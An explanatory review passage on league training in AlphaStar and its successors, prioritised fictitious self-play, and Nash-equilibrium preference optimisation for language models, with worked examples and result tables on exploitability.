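Li and colleagues' clearest figures on this overfitting come from their parallel search for variants of counterfactual regret minimization. Removing one feature from the winning algorithm typically made exploitability about seven times as high in the training games, but only about 7% higher in the others. They used exact best responses and exact payoffs throughout, to measure the quality of the meta-strategy without noise from learning. Their results therefore do not show how well SHOR-PSRO would work in games where PSRO has to learn its responses.

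## The AlphaStar league and its exploiter agents

In policy-space response oracles, every new policy has the same task of beating the current mixture of stored policies. In 2019 the AI company DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, using a population of agents with different tasks. Some agents tried to beat all opponents, while others, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in particular opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) call this population a league in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

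In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings, raise armies and try to destroy everything the other has built. They act at the same time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, with about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Each player commands one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and buildings.

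Even an approximate best response is hard to learn in such a game. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it hasn't yet learned to use them, so trial and error tends to lead it back to ground units. Vinyals and colleagues therefore started every agent from a network trained on 971,000 recorded games to imitate human players. Later training penalized agents for departing from this network's behavior. The agents the researchers meant to keep also sometimes earned rewards for following a strategy taken from a human game.

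### Twelve agents in three roles

The league trained twelve agents at once. From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a future training opponent. Some agents then restarted training from the imitation network.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents; 50% all frozen copies; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Current main agents, or their older copies if it is losing badly | All frozen copies |
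| Adds a frozen copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating the whole league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Resets after adding a copy | Never | Always | 25% of the time |

A main exploiter is the league's version of a fitted opponent. If its chance of winning is below 20%, it plays half its games against older copies of the main agents, which gives it some wins to learn from. Timbers and colleagues' responder in Go needed a similar curriculum to start winning.

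A league exploiter looks for a strategy that no agent in the league can beat. No main exploiter trains against it, so its strategy may be easy to counter once other agents have encountered it. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article published alongside the paper, compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws rather than trying to beat everyone else. The article also reports that fictitious self-play alone had not produced strong agents.

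The league produces one final main agent for each race. Each is a single network that has to play well against everything the league has found, whereas policy-space response oracles produce a mixture of stored policies.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Ordinary fictitious self-play draws opponents evenly from all past policies, however easily the agent beats them. Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) instead draws them according to how well the agent does against them. If *x* is the agent's win rate against an opponent,

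probability of drawing that opponent = f(x) / (sum of f(x) over all candidates)

The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, with *p* > 0. It gives the most weight to the hardest opponents and none to those the agent always beats. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), gives the most weight to opponents of similar strength and none to those the agent always or never beats. Main exploiters use it when they play older copies, and so do struggling main agents.

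Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against A, 60% against B and 20% against C. The last four columns show how often it would meet each opponent.

| Opponent | Win rate | Even draw | 1 − x | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 33% | 4% | 0.3% | 11% |
| B | 60% | 33% | 32% | 20% | 54% |
| C | 20% | 33% | 64% | 80% | 36% |

These weights affect what the agent learns as well as how fast it learns. For example, a change to its policy could raise its win rates against A and B by 4 percentage points each but lower its win rate against C by 5 points. With an even draw, the average win rate rises by 1 point, so training tends to reinforce the change. With the weighting 1 − x, the average changes by 0.04 × 4 + 0.32 × 4 − 0.64 × 5 = −1.76 points, so training tends to push the policy away from it.

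Vinyals and colleagues describe the default weighting as a smooth approximation to max–min optimisation, which maximises the worst result instead of the average. The reason is that an agent whose opponents follow these weights improves in the direction that reduces

sum over opponents of (1 − x)^(p+1)

At *p* = 0 this is the sum of the agent's loss rates, so the agent maximises its average result. At *p* = 1 it is the sum of their squares, which gives large loss rates more influence. As *p* grows, the largest loss rate dominates the sum, and reducing it becomes almost the only way to improve.

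This matters most when the league contains a rare but effective counter-strategy. Suppose an agent beats each of 99 frozen copies 95% of the time but loses to one exploiter 80% of the time. Uniform sampling would give the exploiter 1% of the training games. PFSP would give it 14% at *p* = 1 and 72% at *p* = 2.

However, an agent's worst result within the league may be better than its worst result across all possible opponents, as with the rock-paper-scissors panel that lacked always-scissors. The exploiters search for such missing opponents, and PFSP can only match the agent against the ones they find.

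### What each part of the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the design by training smaller leagues with some parts left out. These tests used one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss games, and at most 10 billion training steps. Each agent in the full league trained for about 190 billion steps, based on the reported speed of about 50,000 steps a second.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
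|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The Elo ratings come from games against a fixed set of test agents. Seventeen had each trained on one hand-picked strategy, and the other 40 were early agents from the full league. The paper's Elo formula uses *e* where the chess formula uses 10, so the total gain of 284 points implies a win rate of about 67%, compared with 84% under the chess formula.

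Relative population performance compares two whole leagues. Each side picks an agent from its own league, using the equilibrium probabilities of the meta-game between them. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂, … for one league and q₁, q₂, … for the other, and W_ij is the first league's average score when its agent *i* meets the other's agent *j*, then

relative population performance = sum over all i and j of ( p_i × q_j × W_ij )

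In rock-paper-scissors, with a win scoring 1 and a tie ½, suppose one league contains rock and paper while the other contains all three moves. The smaller league's best mixture is one-third rock and two-thirds paper, which gives it a relative population performance of 33%. If the other league also lacked scissors, both would score 50%, even though a player who always chose scissors would beat either league's best mixture. Relative population performance, which Vinyals and colleagues present as a measure of exploitability, therefore covers only exploits that use strategies already in the opposing league.

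The AlphaStar paper also compared ways of choosing opponents in a league without exploiters. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against its own past |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, drawn evenly | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, drawn by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| The current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
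| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play has almost as high an Elo as the combination and a far higher one than either fictitious method. But its worst result of 46% means that, on average over training, some earlier version beat it more often than not. The combination learned as quickly as self-play without forgetting how to beat its past versions. If the researchers froze copies as rarely as in the full league, each main agent had only about five past versions in these short runs, so forgetting may have been harder to detect than it would be over 44 days.

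Human data made a much larger difference than the exploiters did. Without it, the Elo rating fell from 1,540 to 149. Agents that started from the imitation network but had no further guidance from human games reached 1,020.

### Grandmaster rating and robustness

AlphaStar's best-known result comes from Battle.net, the game's official online matchmaking service. The final agents played 30 games with each race and won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. They were rated above 99.8% of ranked players and reached Grandmaster, the top division, with all three races.

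Vinyals and colleagues had AlphaStar play under anonymous accounts so that they could measure its strength against opponents who were not adapting to it. They state that the games do not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. They had stopped an earlier round of games while AlphaStar's rating was still rising, because the accounts were no longer anonymous.

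The paper's evidence for robustness comes from inside the league. The main exploiters became less successful as training went on, and the main agents beat a growing share of 17 hand-picked strategies that they had not met in training. Equilibrium mixtures of the league's agents also put most of their weight on recent copies, which suggests that the main agents were not cycling through the same strategies.

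Counting only match-ups with a win rate of at least 70%, the researchers found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league that included an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but not by nearly enough to explain this difference.

The exploiters' success may have fallen because main agents had fewer weaknesses left, or because the exploiters became less able to find them. A main agent trained without interruption for 44 days, while a main exploiter had at most 4 billion steps, or about a day, before it was reset to the imitation network. Over time, the exploiter therefore had to close a larger gap in the same number of steps. Timbers and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in their Go experiments until they changed the training schedule.

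Researchers who watched the published Battle.net games found weaknesses in AlphaStar. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) report in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with unusual strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds gun turrets next to the opponent's base early in the game. The researchers think AlphaStar was vulnerable because it rarely scouted and so didn't know what its opponent was building.

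*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes another loss, in which a human player hid a worker near AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar ignored the worker once it was out of sight, and lost to an attack by workers and defensive structures. The professional player Grzegorz Komincz, who had lost 5–0 to a preliminary version of AlphaStar, said in DeepMind's article that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

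### The cost of the exploiters

Each of the twelve agents trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days, a total of 16,896 TPU-days. Nine were exploiters, so three-quarters of this computation, or 12,672 TPU-days, went into agents whose only purpose was to improve the other three. Each agent also needed 16,000 StarCraft games running at once on ordinary processors, or 192,000 for the whole league.

AlphaStar's league training produced almost 900 frozen copies of its agents. Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) needs an up-to-date estimate of each learner's win rate against these copies, so extra workers played games to supplement the results from training. Vinyals and colleagues used about 130 million games to analyse the finished league.

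Han and colleagues doubt that all the exploiters were worth training. They conjecture that a main agent would do about as well without league exploiters if it played the same number of extra games against past versions of itself. They left league exploiters out of their own design, partly because these had been too weak to challenge their main agent.

### Copying the league with less computation

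Han and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, first tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league using 288 graphics processors (GPUs). They limited training to Zerg-against-Zerg games on one map. By their estimate, AlphaStar's league processed training data about 50 times as fast as theirs.

In a five-day test with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, the main agent kept getting stronger, but nearly all the agents came to rely on the same five types of unit, and the other types gradually disappeared. An earlier 20-day run with a different network ended in much the same way.

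The researchers attribute this partly to the exploiters' schedule. On their hardware, an exploiter needed more than ten days to complete as many steps as AlphaStar's exploiters took between resets. With a shorter schedule, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent, which never stopped training. The match-up may also have contributed, because AlphaStar's Zerg agent used only four unit types in its Battle.net games against other Zerg players.

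Han and colleagues therefore introduced exploiters that did not have to start from the same point each time:

- Specific exploiters started from one of six imitation networks, each tuned to human games that featured a particular unit or strategy.
- Evolutionary exploiters continued from the past exploiter with the highest win rate against the main agent.
- Adaptive evolutionary exploiters continued from one that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, so that it was a challenge without being overwhelming.

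Agents in the new league used a much wider range of units. After 33 days of training, the league's main agent won four of five games against a human player in the Master division, one below Grandmaster.

Training against a strong exploiter can also give the main agent a bad habit. At one point, an exploiter was beating the main agent by walling off its own base and then quickly building aircraft. The main agent began to build anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent walled off its base, before seeing any sign of aircraft. This helped against that exploiter but would waste resources against an opponent who built a wall for another reason.

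### Goal-conditioned exploiters

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, reimplemented AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually stopped winning against the main agent. They suspected that strong opponents had become too hard for exploiters to beat by searching freely through all possible strategies. Their system, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a goal, which is a sequence of buildings and units taken from a set of 193 strategies in human games. The exploiter keeps this goal until its next reset.

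Exploitative exploiters receive one of the strategies the main agent wins with most often. They start as a copy of the main agent and look for better ways to carry out that strategy. Explorative exploiters start from the imitation network and receive a strategy the main agent has failed to follow closely. At each reset, an exploiter becomes explorative 50% of the time and exploitative 30% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it trains without a goal, as exploiters do in AlphaStar.

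ROA-Star needed a different reward from AlphaStar's to get agents to follow unfamiliar strategies. AlphaStar's reward measured how similar the planned and actual build sequences were overall, so an agent could earn most of it by building the common units and skipping the few that made the strategy distinctive. ROA-Star rewards each correct item only up to the first mistake, and training also pushes the agent towards the item it should have built. In a test with six unusual strategies, agents with the old reward never learned to produce the last item. With the new method, agents that had completed all the earlier items produced the last one 50% to 80% of the time.

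After ten days of training on equal hardware, Huang and colleagues played each system's main agent against every agent in both leagues.

| | AlphaStar reimplementation | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

The AlphaStar reimplementation won 70% of its games on average, but at least one opponent beat it 99% of the time. ROA-Star did better partly because of another new feature, which predicts what the opponent is building and rewards the agent for scouting. In separate five-day tests, the AlphaStar reimplementation's lowest win rate against the other versions' main agents was 6%. The lowest rate was 12% for the version that gave exploiters random strategies, 21% for the one with goal-conditioned exploiters, and 50% for the one that also had the prediction feature.

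These tests used only agents that already existed. Huang and colleagues did not report training a new exploiter against the finished main agent, and they think it is hardly possible to measure robustness precisely in a game with so many strategies.

They did test repeated play, which the Battle.net games had left out. Three leading Protoss professionals each played 20 games against ROA-Star, in two sessions a week apart. The players could watch replays during the breaks, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star tied two of the players 10–10 and beat the third 12–8. It also won three of five games against the world's second-ranked Protoss professional at the time.

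ROA-Star started well against all three players, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. It finished level with two of them after leading early, so it must have lost more games than it won against those two later in the test. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that beat it consistently, but 20 games gave the players little time to find one. The two players who finished level had chosen to be paid more for wins than for losses, while the one who lost had chosen a flat fee.

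ROA-Star trained one main agent and three exploiters for 50 days, using 64 GPUs per agent. Together, the agents took about a thirteenth as many training steps as AlphaStar's. However, ROA-Star learned only one race and one map, while AlphaStar learned three races and played its Battle.net games on four maps.

### Smaller leagues in recent research

Recent projects have adapted the league to games that need much less computation. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes StarLite, a league for the bluffing card game Coup with a single main agent, called the champion. Every 50,000 games, the program freezes a copy of the champion and trains an exploiter for 50,000 games. Each exploiter starts from random settings because there are no human games to imitate. The champion chooses its opponents by prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP).

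The poker agent of Murgoci and colleagues trains partly against a league of fixed size without dedicated exploiters. At regular intervals, the current agent plays every member of the league and replaces the one with the lowest Elo rating if that rating is below its own. This keeps the league small and strong, but it could exclude the specialists that AlphaStar's league was designed to keep, because an agent that beats the newest policy and loses to most others would have a low rating.

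Other researchers train populations without exploiters. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares self-play, fictitious play and double oracle in competitive Pokémon, where players choose from about 10¹³⁹ teams. Agents that trained and played with a single team could beat a professional, but even the method that did best in that setting struggled as the number of teams grew.

Li, Ding and colleagues implemented both AlphaStar's league and policy-space response oracles for fighting games such as Street Fighter in *FightLadder* (2024). The agents see only the screen image. One agent learned to beat all 12 of Street Fighter's built-in opponents consistently. In two-player matches, however, they found it difficult to train an agent that a fitted opponent could not exploit, and they cite the lack of human demonstrations to learn from as one reason.

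## Language models scored against their strongest rival policy

When two language models answer the same prompt, someone has to compare the answers to decide which one wins, whereas in poker or StarCraft the rules determine the winner. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses these comparisons to define a game in which each player is a language model, each move is an answer, and a player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer to the other player's.

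### The preference game

Let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′. Its average over prompts and over the answers that two policies give is one policy's win rate against the other, P(π ≻ π′). Munos and colleagues look for the policy whose lowest win rate against any rival is as high as possible:

max over π of ( min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) )

The two policies' win rates add up to 1 and both players have the same options, so the value of the game is one half. A policy's exploitability is therefore one half minus its lowest win rate against any opponent. Papers on language models usually report the "duality gap", which is twice the exploitability and equals NashConv when the policy plays against itself.

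Each player moves only once, so a best response just answers each prompt with the text that wins most often against the policy's answers. Finding that text is hard because there are so many possible answers.

The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does not use an opponent. Developers use people's comparisons of answers to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They assume that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. The same assumption underlies Elo ratings, where the difference between two chess players' ratings is used to predict their results. Developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers.

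Like Elo ratings, these scores cannot represent a cycle. Suppose three groups of people rank three answers to a prompt as follows.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

If two-thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, a policy that always answers A wins only a third of the time against a rival that always answers C. A policy that picks one of the three at random wins half the time against every rival, so its exploitability is 0.

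If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, B has the highest average win rate. A reward model fitted to evenly sampled pairs therefore scores B highest, and a policy that maximises the score always answers B. A rival that always answers A beats that policy 66% of the time. If the shares are 34%, 32% and 34% instead, the same procedure produces a policy that always answers A. The equilibrium policy changes much less, from 36% A, 32% B and 32% C to 32% A, 32% B and 36% C. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided population better than the top-scoring answer does.

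They also show that the two goals can lead to different policies even when the preferences contain no cycle. In their example, three answers have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, which predict every comparison correctly. The policy must give the first answer twice as often as the second. Mixing those two answers in that ratio gives the highest average score, 0.73. Always giving the third answer averages 0.69, yet it beats the mixture 50.5% of the time.

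### One step of Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues train a preference model, a language model that reads two answers and estimates P(y ≻ y′). Its estimates are most reliable for answers like those in its training data. They therefore penalise both players for moving away from a reference model μ, usually the model as it was before this stage of training:

regularised win rate = P(π ≻ π′) − τ × KL(π, μ) + τ × KL(π′, μ)

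KL(π, μ) is the average of ln(π(y)/μ(y)) over the answers that π gives. It is 0 if the two policies are the same and grows as π favours answers that μ rarely gives. The regularised game has exactly one equilibrium.

The penalty also limits the rival. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, give the best response in this game, which plays each answer with probability proportional to

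μ(y) × e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the best responder can change the reference model's odds between two answers by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), which is about 2.7 for τ = 1 and 22,000 for τ = 0.1. A policy that is unexploitable in the regularised game may therefore lose badly in the original game to an answer that the reference model almost never gives.

Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, has two steps per round. It first mixes the current policy with the reference model, then shifts probability towards answers that beat the mixture:

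mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ)

new π(y) ∝ mix(y) × e^(η × P(y ≻ mix))

Here η is the step size, and ∝ means the values are rescaled to add up to 1. In the example with equal groups, suppose the current policy answers A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, while the reference model is uniform. With η = 1 and τ = 0.1, the mixture is about 48% A, 31% B and 21% C. Against this mixture, C wins 53% of the time, A 52% and B 45%. The new policy is about 49% A, 29% B and 22% C.

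Fictitious play needs the average of all past policies, which would mean storing many copies of a large model. In Nash-MD, the latest policy itself converges. After T rounds, its KL distance from the regularised equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With the settings used in the experiments (τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps), this bound is about 12.5, which is too loose to be very informative. The proof also assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for every answer.

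For language models, Munos and colleagues use an approximation. The current policy and the mixture each answer a prompt, and the preference model compares the answers. Training makes the policy's answer more likely if its chance of winning, less the penalty, exceeds one half. The setting β controls the reference model's weight in the mixture. At β = 0 the policy trains by self-play, and at β = 1 it trains only to beat the reference model.

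### Self-play with win rates as rewards

Swamy, Dann and colleagues prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that one learner can play both sides because the game is symmetric. In the version for language models, the policy would give several answers to each prompt, a judge would compare them, and each answer's reward would be the share of comparisons it wins. The reward for a given answer would therefore fall as the policy learns to give better ones.

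As in fictitious play, the guarantee covers only the average policy. Swamy and colleagues tested the method on games with three options, where they could calculate the equilibrium, and on simulated robots. In the cyclic three-option games it came very close to the equilibrium, whereas training with a reward model settled on a single option. When they flipped some of the judge's verdicts at random, the reward model did better on some robot tasks, probably because it averaged out the errors. They left language models for later work.

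Zhou and colleagues' method, EGPO, looks ahead by computing a provisional next policy, then updates the current policy using win rates against the provisional one. In theory, the latest policy's distance from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a steady percentage with each update, and errors in the estimated win rates add only a fixed amount to the final distance.

### Testing policies against a pool of rivals

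Munos and colleagues trained policies to summarise texts and compared 14 of these policies in pairs. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model than the one used as the preference model in training, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match-up. The win rates have margins of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. The table shows some of the policies, with each one's lowest win rate against the other 13.

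| Policy | Against the reference model | Lowest win rate | Strongest rival in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | 40.2% | Nash-MD, β = 0.125 |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 40.8% | Nash-MD, β = 0.125 |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 53.0% | Nash-MD, β = 0.375 |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 23.8% | Nash-MD, β = 0.125 |
| Trained only to beat the reference model | 94.3% | 14.8% | RLHF |

RLHF would rank first if the reference model were the only opponent. Testing against the whole pool showed that RLHF's exploitability is at least 9.8 percentage points, according to this judge. It revealed no weakness in Nash-MD with β = 0.125, but nobody trained a rival against that policy.

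*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical review, cites that policy's 59.8% win rate against RLHF. Munos and colleagues caution that their experiments do not show which method is better, because RLHF learned from a reward model and the other methods learned from a preference model.

The policy trained only to beat the reference model did so less often than any of the other 12 trained policies. Its regularised win rate under the preference model was also the lowest, at 93.3%. This counts against the suggestion by Munos and colleagues that it overfitted to the preference model, because an overfitted policy should score well under that model. The policy was trained to maximise this win rate, but Nash-MD with β = 0.125 reached 98.6%, so the policy fell well short of a best response. One possible reason is that a policy that already wins nearly every comparison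 has little left to learn from.

Zhou and colleagues measured duality gaps only in small simulated games with a known table of preferences. For language models, they compared win rates instead. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with each of six methods and used another copy of the same model as the judge in both training and testing. The EGPO policy won about 77% of comparisons with the reference model. It also beat the policies trained with the other five methods, although its lead over the closest, magnetic preference optimization (MPO), was only 0.6 to 3.1 points.

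They report non-transitive preferences because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference model. Both methods beat the reference model, so these results do not form a cycle. All six methods and the reference model can be ranked so that each policy beats every one below it. As in the Elo example without a cycle, the results conflict with a single score per policy, but they do not show that these policies need to randomise to avoid exploitation.

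### Scores against fixed answers

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) also state a worst-case goal, which is to minimise the duality gap. However, the main results reported in this field are often win rates against one fixed opponent.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced SPPO, a self-play training method, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral-7B trained with SPPO won 31.0% of comparisons, or 28.5% after a correction for answer length. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) combined SPPO with a preference model that can represent cyclic preferences and tested the result on the same benchmark.

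*S-SPPO* (2026) reports a length-corrected win rate of 40.95% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 38.77% for SPPO. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, S-SPPO's win rate rose to 47.46%, an increase about three times as large as the difference between the two training methods.

These scores put a lower bound on exploitability. If Mistral-7B wins 31% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, its exploitability in the unrestricted game is at least 19 points. But GPT-4 Turbo may win because it is more capable, and choosing differently among the answers Mistral-7B can produce might not close that gap.

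Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, look for an equilibrium without further training. For each prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model writes 64 answers and a preference model compares all 2,016 pairs. Their two methods are Best-of-Nash, which computes the exact equilibrium of the resulting table of preferences and draws the final answer from it, and Nash Mirror Descent, which approximates that equilibrium with less computation.

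DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the methods' answers against reference answers from each dataset. A draw counts as half a win.

| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

With 100 prompts per dataset, each figure has a standard error of up to about 5 points, so the test cannot distinguish between the two methods. It also does not measure the duality gap, which is the subject of the theory.

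Hosseini and colleagues prove that Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C is 1 divided by the probability of the base model's least likely answer. The proof requires at least 4C × ln(2/ε) sampled answers. If ε is 0.01, 64 samples are enough for only three equally likely answers. A real language model can give far more, so the guarantee does not usefully apply to the experiments.

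*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defines the win rate against the base model that supplies the candidate answers. It notes that any other source of answers could replace the base model, which would include a rival fitted to the policy.

### What a fitted rival would cost

Training a rival takes about as much computation as training the policy. Munos and colleagues produced 13 policies from 11 training runs of 10,000 steps each, not counting the search for good settings. Training a rival for their best policy would have taken one more 10,000-step run. Training one for each of the 13 would have taken 130,000 steps, more than the 110,000 in the original runs.

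A single training run could easily miss the policy's weaknesses, as the failed attempt to fit a best response to the reference model suggests. Testers could instead start the rival from the strongest policy in the pool and repeat the training with several random seeds, but this would still give only a lower bound on exploitability.

Because each player moves only once, a tester could use an approach that takes less compute. For each prompt, the tester could collect 64 candidate answers, compare each with 16 answers from the policy, and keep the one that wins most often. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, 100 prompts require 204,800 judgements. Comparing each chosen answer with 16 new answers from the policy, to avoid selection bias in the final score, takes another 3,200. A test against one fixed answer per prompt takes 200. The search would miss any winning answer not among the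 64 candidates.

In both approaches, the fitted rival learns what the judge prefers, so it may win with answers that the judge overrates and people would not prefer. This problem does not arise in poker, where the rules determine who wins. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a small duality gap as "a formal certificate of approximate alignment", but the certificate is only as reliable as the preferences used to compute the gap. Testing the rival with a different judge, as Munos and colleagues did for their policies, can expose some of these false wins, but finding errors that both judges share requires comparisons by people.
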